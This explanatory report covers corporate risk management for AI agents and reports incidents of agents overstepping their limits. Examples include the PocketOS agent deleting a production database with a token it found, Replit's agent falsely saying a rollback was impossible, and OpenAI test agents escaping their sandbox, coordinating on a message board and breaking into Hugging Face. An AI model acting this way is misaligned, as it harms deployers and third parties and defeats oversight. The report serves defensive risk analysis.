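# How companies assess and manage the risks of misaligned and fast-improving AI models

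## How a company takes on an AI model, and which risks it counts

Most companies that use artificial intelligence buy it instead of building it. A handful of providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train large general-purpose models and sell access to them, and software vendors sell products that run on those models. A company that uses such a model in its own work or products is a deployer. At first, deployers mostly used models to draft and summarise text, which a person then read. An agent is a model with tools attached, so it can also carry out steps on computer systems, such as sending a payment, editing a database or running code.

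Companies' established procedures for buying software and tracking its risks assume that a product does what its makers specified until somebody changes it. An AI agent works from instructions in ordinary language, and nobody can list in advance everything it will do with them. The model it runs on is also replaced every few months. A risk manager therefore has to judge whether the model will stay within its instructions and how long that judgement will remain valid.

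Many companies are still working out how to govern AI agents. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for a January 2026 report. Of these, 74% expected their companies to use agents at least moderately by 2027, but only 21% said their organisation had a mature way of governing them. Respondents graded their own employers, and Deloitte sells advice on the subject, so the exact figures call for some caution.

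### From request to renewal

The accounts department of a hypothetical building-materials wholesaler wants an AI agent to process supplier invoices. The agent will read each invoice, match it to an order, enter it in the ledger and schedule the payment.

The head of accounts payable makes the request and becomes the business owner, the person who is accountable for the agent as long as it runs. She describes the task, the data the agent will read, the actions it may take without asking, and how her staff would manage if it stopped. The security team then checks which accounts the agent will use, where the invoices go once they leave the company's systems, and who can switch the agent off. It usually pushes for least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. Lawyers check the contract for any right to train models on the company's data, the cap on liability,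 and the notice the supplier must give before it changes or retires a model.

The next step is third-party risk management, the checks a company makes on its suppliers before and during a contract. Staff ask suppliers about their finances, security certificates, past incidents and subcontractors. With AI, the supplier often relies on another company's model. The wholesaler signs with a software vendor whose product runs on a provider's model, but the wholesaler has no contract with that provider. It depends on the vendor's assurances and the provider's publications for evidence of how the model behaves. The main publication is the system card, which covers the model's capabilities, safety tests and known faults.

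A committee or a senior executive weighs the purchase against the company's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk its board has agreed to accept, and approves it, usually with conditions. In this case the agent may schedule payments by itself, but it must get a clerk's approval before changing a supplier's bank details, a checkpoint known as an approval gate. After a pilot, the agent goes live. Staff check samples of its work, and when the contract comes up for renewal a year later, the owner reports on use, cost and incidents.

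Several departments have now taken part in the decision, and most large companies group them into three lines of defence. Hyperproof's *The IIA's New Three Lines Model for Risk Assurance* describes the classic version. Business operations are the first line, because they own the risk and manage it day by day. Compliance, legal, security and other oversight functions are the second, and an independent audit function is the third. At the wholesaler, accounts payable runs the agent, the security and legal teams challenge the plan, and internal audit later checks whether everyone did what the approval required.

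The scheme comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body. The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a revised version dated 8 July 2026, now called simply the Three Lines Model and written mainly for boards. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the revision kept the core structure and expanded the discussion of accountability, independence and coordination. The IIA's 2020 text placed ultimate accountability above all the lines, with the governing body, which in most companies means the board. Banks often add a specialist second-line team for model risk management, the practice of listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models a firm relies on. The wholesaler has no such team, and its second-line staff know contracts and firewalls well but may never have tested a language model.

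### The risk register

These people share a risk register, a list of things that could go wrong, each with an owner, a score and a set of controls. The IIA divides enterprise risk management into five activities (identify, assess, manage, monitor and report), and a company records the results in the register.

Many registers score a risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of one to five. The wholesaler enters "agent changes supplier bank details without approval". Before counting any controls, it gives this a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 4, for an inherent risk of 16. It then counts two controls: an instruction telling the agent to refer every such change to a clerk, and a weekly reconciliation of payments. With those in place, it lowers the likelihood to 2 and the impact to 3. This gives a residual risk of 6, which the executive compares with the risk appetite.

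Most of the fall in likelihood comes from the instruction, which works only as far as the model follows it. If the company had set its payment system to reject any change of bank details that lacked a clerk's code, that control would hold whatever the agent did. A risk register usually has one column for both kinds of control. The score of 6 therefore rests on an unstated assumption that this version of the model will follow the instruction, and the company may not review the entry when the vendor moves to the next version.

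### Alignment and loss of control

The assumption concerns alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set. Researchers use the word for large questions about the goals of future systems, but in an accounts department it refers more narrowly to what the agent does when a rule keeps it from finishing a task. Alignment is separate from capability, since a more capable model may understand a rule better but also find more ways around it.

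Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its authority and those responsible cannot promptly notice, stop or reverse it. Suppose an agent alters a supplier's bank details and a clerk restores them ten minutes later. This is an out-of-scope action, meaning one that the deployer did not intend or authorise, but it is not a loss of control. If nobody notices until the end of the week and the bank cannot recall the money, the company has lost control of that payment, even if the agent's abilities are modest. The outcome therefore depends heavily on logs, backups and off switches, which the company can improve without knowing anything about the model.

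### Error, manipulation and overstepping

On a Tuesday, the wholesaler's agent replaces a timber supplier's bank details and schedules a payment of £38,000, which goes to the wrong account. The wholesaler finds the error on Friday when it reconciles its accounts. The log shows the agent's account name, the time, and the old and new bank account numbers, but at least three different sequences of events would produce the same entry.

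| | What happened | Where the evidence lies | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent mixed up two suppliers with similar names and "corrected" the record, without treating this as a change of bank details | The two supplier records; the same slip when staff rerun the task | Better matching rules, more test cases |
| Manipulation | A fraudster hid text in an invoice, telling the agent to use a new account | The invoice file | Screening of incoming documents; a call to the supplier |
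| Overstepping | The supplier had sent new details, with a misprint. The agent's working notes restate the rule about consent, record that the clerk is on leave, and go on to make the change so as to meet the due date | The working notes; earlier attempts that failed | A gate inside the payment system, narrower access |

In each history, the agent used a valid account with permissions the company had given it, so the security software had no intruder to detect. The register has one line for the event, which will now show one occurrence at a cost of £38,000. If the register also has a field for the cause, somebody will probably enter "AI error".

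People usually say that an agent that oversteps a limit does so "knowingly." The word should mean only that the limit was in the material the agent was working from, that the agent's own output referred to it, and that the agent acted against it anyway. It doesn't imply awareness or malice. The evidence is also imperfect, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action, and an agent may overstep without writing anything that reveals it. Different causes can contribute to the same failure. For example, hidden text in an invoice is more likely to work on a model that already tends to disregard its rules.

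The likelihood score means something different for errors, fraud and overstepping. Staff can estimate an error rate by sampling. If the agent mishandles one change in 2,000 and the company makes 400 changes a year, the company should expect one such mistake every five years. Past counts of fraud are a poor guide to future fraud, because fraudsters return to what works. How often the agent oversteps depends on how often it meets an obstacle, such as a clerk on leave, and a pilot in a quiet month may contain no obstacles. The rate of overstepping can also change suddenly with a new version of the model.

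Business writing tends to group these different problems together. *Your AI Agents Can Go Rogue Without You Knowing* (Chen, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of a data-recovery firm, uses "rogue AI" for systems that depart from established behaviour or give unpredictable results, with or without malicious intent. It includes misread goals, data leaks and unauthorised changes, and recommends the same remedies for each: a governance framework, monitoring, incident rehearsals and a risk council. These measures are reasonable, but with them alone the wholesaler would still not know whether to fix its matching rules, screen its post or take away the agent's access to bank details.

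### Four exposures

The risks described so far come from an agent that the company bought and runs. These are the risks that a purchase review catches best. The company also has the most control over them, because it grants the agent's permissions, keeps its logs and can turn it off.

A supplier's AI system can also harm the company. The wholesaler's payroll bureau may run an agent with access to the salaries and bank details of all the wholesaler's staff. The wholesaler did not choose that model and may not know it exists. It can question the bureau, add notification requirements to the contract, and limit the data it shares, but if something goes wrong, it will have to rely on someone else's account of what happened.

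A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it, including attackers, so better models can put a company at risk even if it hasn't bought any AI. The company's risk register will already list cyber-attack, with a likelihood score and a target for installing security updates. Both were set when skilled intruders were scarcer and the target made sense, and neither changes automatically when a new model comes out.

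Finally, the model a company relies on may change or become unavailable. Providers update models, retire old versions, change prices and restrict access. A process built around one model's behavior may then work less well or stop working. This risk has little to do with alignment, since even a model that follows instructions perfectly can become unavailable. It belongs under business continuity, and the standard precaution is a fallback model that the company has tested in advance and can switch to.

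These exposures usually have different owners, such as the business unit, procurement, the security team and whoever handles business continuity. A company that lists them separately in its risk register can miss a shared cause. The invoice agent, the payroll bureau and the wholesaler's customer-service software may all run on the same provider's model, and a fault in that model or its withdrawal would affect all three on the same day.

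### Why speed matters

A yearly review suits products that change about once a year, as the leading AI model did for a while. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, by Epoch's count, the lead changed 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. At that rate, a company that reviewed its choice of model once a year would miss about seven changes of leader between reviews.

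Staying with one provider does not reduce the pace of change much. In Epoch AI's table, eight of the 17 changes in the top-scoring model replaced one OpenAI model with another. The margins are often small, though. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 162.5 points against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and the 90% range around each score is about six points wide. A change of leader is therefore weak evidence that the new model is better. The evidence for the overall trend is stronger. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older kind.

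METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a different measure, the time horizon. This is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. If the horizon doubles every *d* months and a company reviews its models every *T* months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) between reviews. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, so the horizon grows eightfold between annual reviews. If the committee approved an agent that could manage two-hour tasks, its successor would manage sixteen-hour tasks by renewal. Growth is slower over the whole series, back to GPT-2, for which METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days, or a factor of about 3.6 a year. Quarterly reviews would reduce the growth between reviews to a factor of about 1.7, even at the faster rate.

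Figures from November 2026 show no sign of a slowdown. The AI commentator Zvi names five new models from three providers in a single issue, *AI #195*: Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI, and Hydrogen and Neon from Google. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Outsiders can check little of this. METR's testers say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, although they could publish their main conclusions freely.

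The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to thirty is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The wholesaler therefore can't take eight times the task length to mean eight times the ability, let alone eight times the risk.

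The tasks themselves are the larger difficulty. Test designers prefer work that a computer can mark, and a computer cannot mark how well a model handles invoices with missing pages or quarrelsome suppliers. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. OpenAI's figures for its own research staff vary widely by task. *Research acceleration* puts the success rate of agents working alone at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing one kind of infrastructure code. But across the same tasks, the estimated success rate for work that would take a person two to four hours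 doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from such data that models can handle far shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. His evidence comes from AI laboratories, whose work is no more like a wholesaler's than METR's tests are, but his general point holds for a buyer, who cannot substitute a single index for a trial on the company's own invoices. A time horizon based on a 50% success rate is also of little use for payments, where one failure in a hundred would be too many. A buyer may also find no figure for the version on offer, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may arrive some time after a release, or never.

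These measures also don't cover whether a model keeps to its instructions. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that "mission creep" is a common result. This is one commentator's judgment from the first days after a release, but a company that chose the model by index alone would have had no warning of the problem.

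Rapid model improvement affects the four exposures differently. The wholesaler may be able to keep its own agent on one dated version of a model (version pinning) and repeat its checks before moving to another, but a pinned version lasts only as long as the provider keeps it running. The wholesaler's payroll bureau will upgrade on its own schedule, and attackers can start using a new model as soon as they get access to it. Scheduled reviews work tolerably well for the pinned agent. For the rest, a company does better to reopen the register entry when a model is released, a provider gives notice of a retirement, a supplier has an incident, or someone asks to give the agent one more permission.

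## A company's own agent deletes its database: PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to take bookings, record payments and track vehicles. On the afternoon of Friday, 24 April 2026, one of the company's own AI agents deleted the software's database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the event the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, while his customers were still missing their records.

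The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems.

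To do this, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that works like a password when a program sends commands to another system. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted any command that came with it. The agent sent one command, Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation, and the data was gone nine seconds later.

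The volume held the live production database and its backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, staff had no record of the people who came to collect rental cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

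When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules. The rule it quoted bans destructive git commands unless the user explicitly asks for them. Read literally, that rule did not apply, because git is a program for tracking versions of code and deleting a disk is not a git command. Crane later showed his rules file on camera in an interview, and ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, which is based on that interview, describes a broader ban on destructive commands.

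Thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, but it had restored the data by Monday. Crane and Railway's chief executive both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". PocketOS therefore lost a weekend's work and some goodwill, but probably not three months of bookings.

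The original account of the incident has persisted despite the correction. ServiceNow's chief executive repeated it to a conference audience of 25,000 on 5 May, and *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the backups were deleted and does not mention a recovery. Risk managers who use such incidents to estimate losses should look for follow-up reports.

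### Replit and Amazon

A similar deletion had made news in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code on request. Although he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, the agent deleted his production database. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data.

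Large companies have had trouble with agents too. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud business lost one customer-facing system for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to it. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) attributes this account to four people familiar with the matter, who said the agent had concluded that it should "delete and recreate the environment". The engineers had not obtained a second person's approval, which such changes normally need.

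Amazon replied that a misconfigured role with overly broad permissions had caused the problem, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. The interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and no customers asked about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's report of a second outage at the cloud business. But it made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests that it saw a gap in human approval as well as in permissions.

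### The model, the access rights or the backups

The accounts of the PocketOS deletion come from people and companies with something at stake. Crane, who blamed Cursor, Railway and the backup design, had already contacted lawyers. Railway wants to keep its customers. ServiceNow, which says the model did not fail, sells software for controlling agents.

The evidence of a fault in the model is strong but limited. Nobody disputes that the agent deleted a storage volume without being asked, using a token nobody had given it for the task. If it really mistook the volume for a staging one, that was an error, but it overstepped by using the token at all. Buying a better model was not an obvious remedy, since Crane was already paying for Anthropic's flagship.

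The agent's admission is weaker evidence than it seems. A model's account of its own actions is imperfect evidence anyway, and the agent wrote this one after the event, in answer to a question. ServiceNow's interviewer asked Crane whether the reply came from the same session. What the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence. A company could learn still more by rerunning the task several hundred times on a copy of the system, with a harmless token in the same file, and counting how often the agent uses it, because one deletion doesn't show whether to expect another after a hundred such tasks or a million.

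The evidence is strongest on access rights. PocketOS and Railway agree that the token could do anything in the account, but they disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a more limited one. Crane says Railway offered no way to narrow a token's powers. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, but concedes that the setup process did not make the right one obvious.

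A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, however. Web domains usually point to live services, so a token for managing them would probably have needed access to production. Of the types on Abdelwahab's list, only a login scheme for outside applications is limited to particular commands. The Daily WTF, a site where programmers discuss software failures, also faults PocketOS for keeping the token in its code. That criticism holds whoever is right about the token types, because the agent could not have used the token without finding it.

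Amazon's defence of Kiro also rests on access, and it is partly right, because a role with excessive permissions would let any script delete the environment. But a script deletes something only if somebody wrote that step into it, whereas Kiro, according to the Financial Times, chose that step itself. Permissions that caused no trouble for years can become dangerous when a company gives them to a tool that chooses its own steps.

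The backup design explains why the loss was so large, but not why the deletion happened. Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, whether or not a customer sets up backups, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable. The recovery supports his claim that another copy existed, but PocketOS could not see it or restore from it for most of that weekend.

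Better access control would have made the deletion less likely, and better backups would have made it less damaging. A company can improve both without help from the model's provider, so they are a good place to start even if the model was at fault.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, would probably have prevented the deletion. An agent repairing a staging environment needs only staging credentials, and a token for live systems belongs in a secrets manager, which releases credentials only to approved users. Setting this up mostly takes staff time, because someone has to work out what access each task requires and update the permissions when the task changes. Tight access also puts more obstacles in an agent's way, and the PocketOS incident began when the agent met an obstacle. If one powerful token remains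 within reach, restricting the others may even make the agent more likely to look for it.

Railway's system could not distinguish the agent from an ordinary deployment script, because both would present the same kind of token. An agent with a separate identity has its own account, permissions and name in the log. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. If Kiro, one of those tools, had had its own, narrower account, it would not have inherited the engineer's misconfigured role. Separate identities add administrative work, because companies must open, review and close accounts as agents are added and removed. A separate identity alone would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because anyone who holds a token of this kind can use it. Tokens that expire within minutes reduce that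 danger.

An allow-list names the commands an agent may use and blocks everything else. It has to be enforced outside the agent, unlike PocketOS's rules, which were only text for the model to read. One way to enforce it is with a gateway, a program that all the agent's traffic must pass through. A gateway would have blocked the deletion, because nobody would put "delete volume" on a list for routine staging work.

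The gateway must also be the agent's only route to outside systems. The PocketOS agent sent a raw web request, which an allow-list covering only its official tools would not have blocked. Abdelwahab claims that an agent cannot go rogue through Railway's dedicated agent connection, which offers a fixed set of tools. For the same reason, that claim holds at most for agents with no other route to Railway. Allow-lists also block legitimate steps that nobody foresaw. Developers with a deadline then ask for broader entries, and a single entry such as "run any script" can make the rest of the list useless.

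A list sets in advance what an agent may do, while authorisation at the moment of action checks each command, including which agent sent it, for which task and on which data. Railway's system checked only that the token was valid, then ran the command. A check that also compared the task with the volume would have blocked a staging task from acting on a production volume. Such checks slow every command slightly and depend on correct labels. If staging and production share a volume, a possibility raised by the agent's admission, a volume marked "staging" could still contain live data.

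### Asking a person first

An approval gate would have held the deletion until somebody at PocketOS agreed to it. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as those sent by text message, because an agent can type "DELETE" itself.

If the agent had written the approval request while mistaking the volume for a staging one, Crane might have read "delete staging volume to fix credential error" and agreed. A request that Railway generated from its own records could have named the production database and shown when customers last used it.

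Approval steps usually fail because people stop reading what they are asked to approve. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) notes that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can choose which actions need their permission, and that some let it do more without asking to save time. Alexey Grigorev, the coder in the title, let the agent both prepare and carry out changes. A setup mistake on a new laptop led it to treat his live website as something it could safely delete. Grigorev recovered the data with Amazon's help and wrote that he had removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion.

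An Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". Reviewers may also miss serious errors. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code review, described AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have crashed the company's production database.

Waiting for approval slows work, which gives everyone a reason to avoid it. Amazon's retail site had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, including one of six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Even so, in an internal note described by Fortune (2026), Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Limiting the extra checks to critical systems is sensible, because a reviewer who gets three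 hundred requests a day probably won't read them all.

### Stopping the agent and restoring the data

ServiceNow sells what its chief executive calls a "kill switch", which can pause or stop any agent in a company with one action. Lichtenberg describes a staged demonstration in which an executive revoked an agent's permissions with one button after an alert about hidden instructions in the agent. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to react.

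An automatic stop is faster, but it has to trigger at the right point. The agent deleted the database with a single command, so a rule that responded to deleted data would have acted too late, but a rule that halted the agent when it opened a file containing a production token could have worked. False alarms are the main drawback in daily use, and stopping an agent halfway through a job can leave a system in a worse state than before. The software also isn't cheap. ServiceNow offered the product free for a year and valued the offer at $2 million.

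Railway's main fix was to allow 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion ordered by a program, as it already did for deletions made through its website. Previously, commands sent by programs took effect at once. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, as Crane did within minutes, and data that a company does want to erase now remains for two more days.

Backups that the agent could not reach would have let PocketOS restore its own data, perhaps from the night before. Such backups need a separate account and separate credentials, and preferably a lock that prevents anyone from deleting them for a set period. LMG Security, a consultancy, suggests asking whether an agent or attacker with production access could also wipe the means of recovery. The company has to pay for storage and for regular practice at restoring data, because otherwise it may not discover that a backup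 is faulty until it needs it. Even a working backup lacks any data added since it was made, and it cannot reverse a payment or undo the leak of a customer list. Without a usable backup, the loss can be permanent. In a later case, months of work disappeared, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

### What the controls are worth

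In an invented example, a software company's agent takes 600,000 actions a year, and one action in a million destroys important data. Each such event costs $2 million before any insurance payout. The company should expect 0.6 events a year and an annual loss of 0.6 × $2 million = $1.2 million.

The company considers two controls. Backups that the agent can't access cut the cost of an event to $50,000. An approval gate blocks 80% of destructive actions, which leaves 0.12 events a year. The last column shows the situation a few years later, when a better model makes half as many destructive errors per action but the company uses it ten times as much.

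| Controls | Expected annual loss now (600,000 actions, 1 in 1 million destructive) | Expected annual loss later (6 million actions, 1 in 2 million destructive) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,200,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Approval gate | $240,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Unreachable backups | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Both | $6,000 | $30,000 |

The expected loss rises fivefold in every row, even though the model has improved. A provider can therefore truthfully report that its new model is safer while the customer's expected loss grows.

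How much each control saves depends on which controls the company already has. The gate saves $960,000 a year by itself, but it adds only $24,000 a year once the backups exist, which may not cover the cost of the reviewers' time. The gate would still be worth having for payments and disclosures, because a backup cannot undo them.

A first year without any events would also be weak evidence that the controls work. If 0.6 events are expected without controls, and events are independent, the chance of having none that year is about 55%. If three are expected, as in the later period, the chance falls to about 5%.

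The 80% catch rate is the least certain figure in the example. If the gate covered every action, reviewers would get 2,400 requests per working day at the start. At ten seconds each, these would take one person nearly seven hours, and fewer than one request a year would be destructive. If the gate covered only the one action in a thousand that cannot be undone, reviewers would get two or three requests a day, rising to 24 when use grows tenfold. If they then began to skim and caught only 40% of destructive requests, the later loss with the gate alone would be $3.6 million instead of $1.2 million.

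The bottom row also assumes that the backups always survive. At PocketOS, one token gave access to both the database and the backups stored with it. If the agent deletes the backups in one event out of ten, the average cost of an event rises from $50,000 to $245,000, and the expected annual loss with both controls in place rises from $6,000 to $29,400.

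## A supplier's agents break into another company: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test and did not connect them to the break-in until 20 July. Hugging Face had no control over these agents, whereas PocketOS had chosen the agent that deleted its database and could have limited what that agent could access.

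The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and on a research model it never meant to release. It switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions to measure everything the models could do. The agents got out of the test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in supporting software. They then searched outside websites for material about the test.

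OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. But about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

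In a later timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to the test. But the transcripts that METR studied suggest that the agents had already worked out the answers and were mostly looking for clues about the automatic scorer, which they expected to disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Companies often rate the likelihood of an attack by what a thief would want from them, such as money or customer records, and that method would not have predicted this attack.

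The intrusion was extensive but did limited lasting harm. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to private code, but the change never reached the live service. By Hugging Face's count, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company's published software was clean. Even so, staff worked around the clock to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

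Hugging Face cannot attribute the outcome entirely to its defences, because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, while the attack was still going on, and METR could not establish why.

### Two investigations of one attack

Until 20 July, each company was looking at its own half of the event. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure give these dates.

| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
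|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the test; they decide it can continue | |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, shut it down, and restart the tests two days later | |
| 11–13 July | The tests continue | Agents break into production servers |
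| 16 July | | The company discloses the attack, without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 17 July | Staff contact Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data is affected | |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own network | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and tell the company | Staff confirm that they have already replaced two of these credentials |
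| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using language models that separate real warnings from routine noise. The two companies then identified the attacker by comparing records. The credentials matched, and Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

OpenAI lost control of these agents despite having had warnings. Staff investigated the alert of 27 June and let the test continue, and the people who led the response in early July did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. A deployer in the same position would benefit more from deciding who has the authority to stop an agent than from adding another alert.

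### A risk outside the supplier file

The attack does not fit the exposures a company normally lists. Hugging Face had not deployed the agents, and none of its suppliers had used them on its behalf. The intrusion looked like a cyber-attack, but no criminal was involved. OpenAI was one of Hugging Face's customers, so a search of its supplier list would have missed the relationship.

A standard supplier questionnaire covers the product a company buys and the business that sells it, but usually not what an AI provider does with models it has not released. A company that buys nothing from the provider would not send it a questionnaire.

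Smaller companies can also get drawn in. *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, a briefing by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that the agents used four accounts at four outside services. One belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, who had left a system open to anyone on the internet. The agents used that system as a base for attacking Hugging Face, a company the customer may never have dealt with. Modal says its own platform was not breached.

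Other AI companies disclosed similar incidents in the same months, and what they told the affected organisations varied. On 30 July, at least three months after the earliest of the tests involved, Anthropic said that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had altered another company's internal systems after an outside testing firm mistakenly gave it internet access. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Meta has not named the company or explained what the model changed, and that Google also traced its incident to a misconfigured test. According to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, it emerged in September that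 an OpenAI agent doing research had hacked a national healthcare database in Australia. OpenAI notified affected organisations in batches. It had reached dozens by 25 September and soon afterwards gave a total of more than 100. It had told Hugging Face on the same day it linked its agents to the break-in there, which had ended a week earlier.

These totals will probably rise, since OpenAI is still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security "incidents". ITPro called these "breaches", but an incident may be only a failed attempt.

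### Whether the attack applies to ordinary business agents

OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented" and a "warning shot". It believes that companies should no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs people to direct it, and that other models will soon have comparable abilities. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* accepts that the agents carried out a complete attack by themselves. But the techniques were mostly familiar, and most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered were part of failed attempts. Recorded Future, which sells security intelligence, is more concerned that OpenAI removed the models' safeguards without adding enough isolation, monitoring and automatic shutdown to compensate.

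OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports much of that criticism. It concedes that OpenAI's systems for monitoring models' written reasoning were not running on these tests, and that early signals should have triggered a faster response. The agents were capable enough to get so far, and the missing controls allowed them to keep going for days.

The missing safeguards are also the main reason to doubt that a customer's agent would do the same. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers get, and found that the tendency to break into computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also tried having a second model review risky commands before they ran, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary, and METR did not check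 them.

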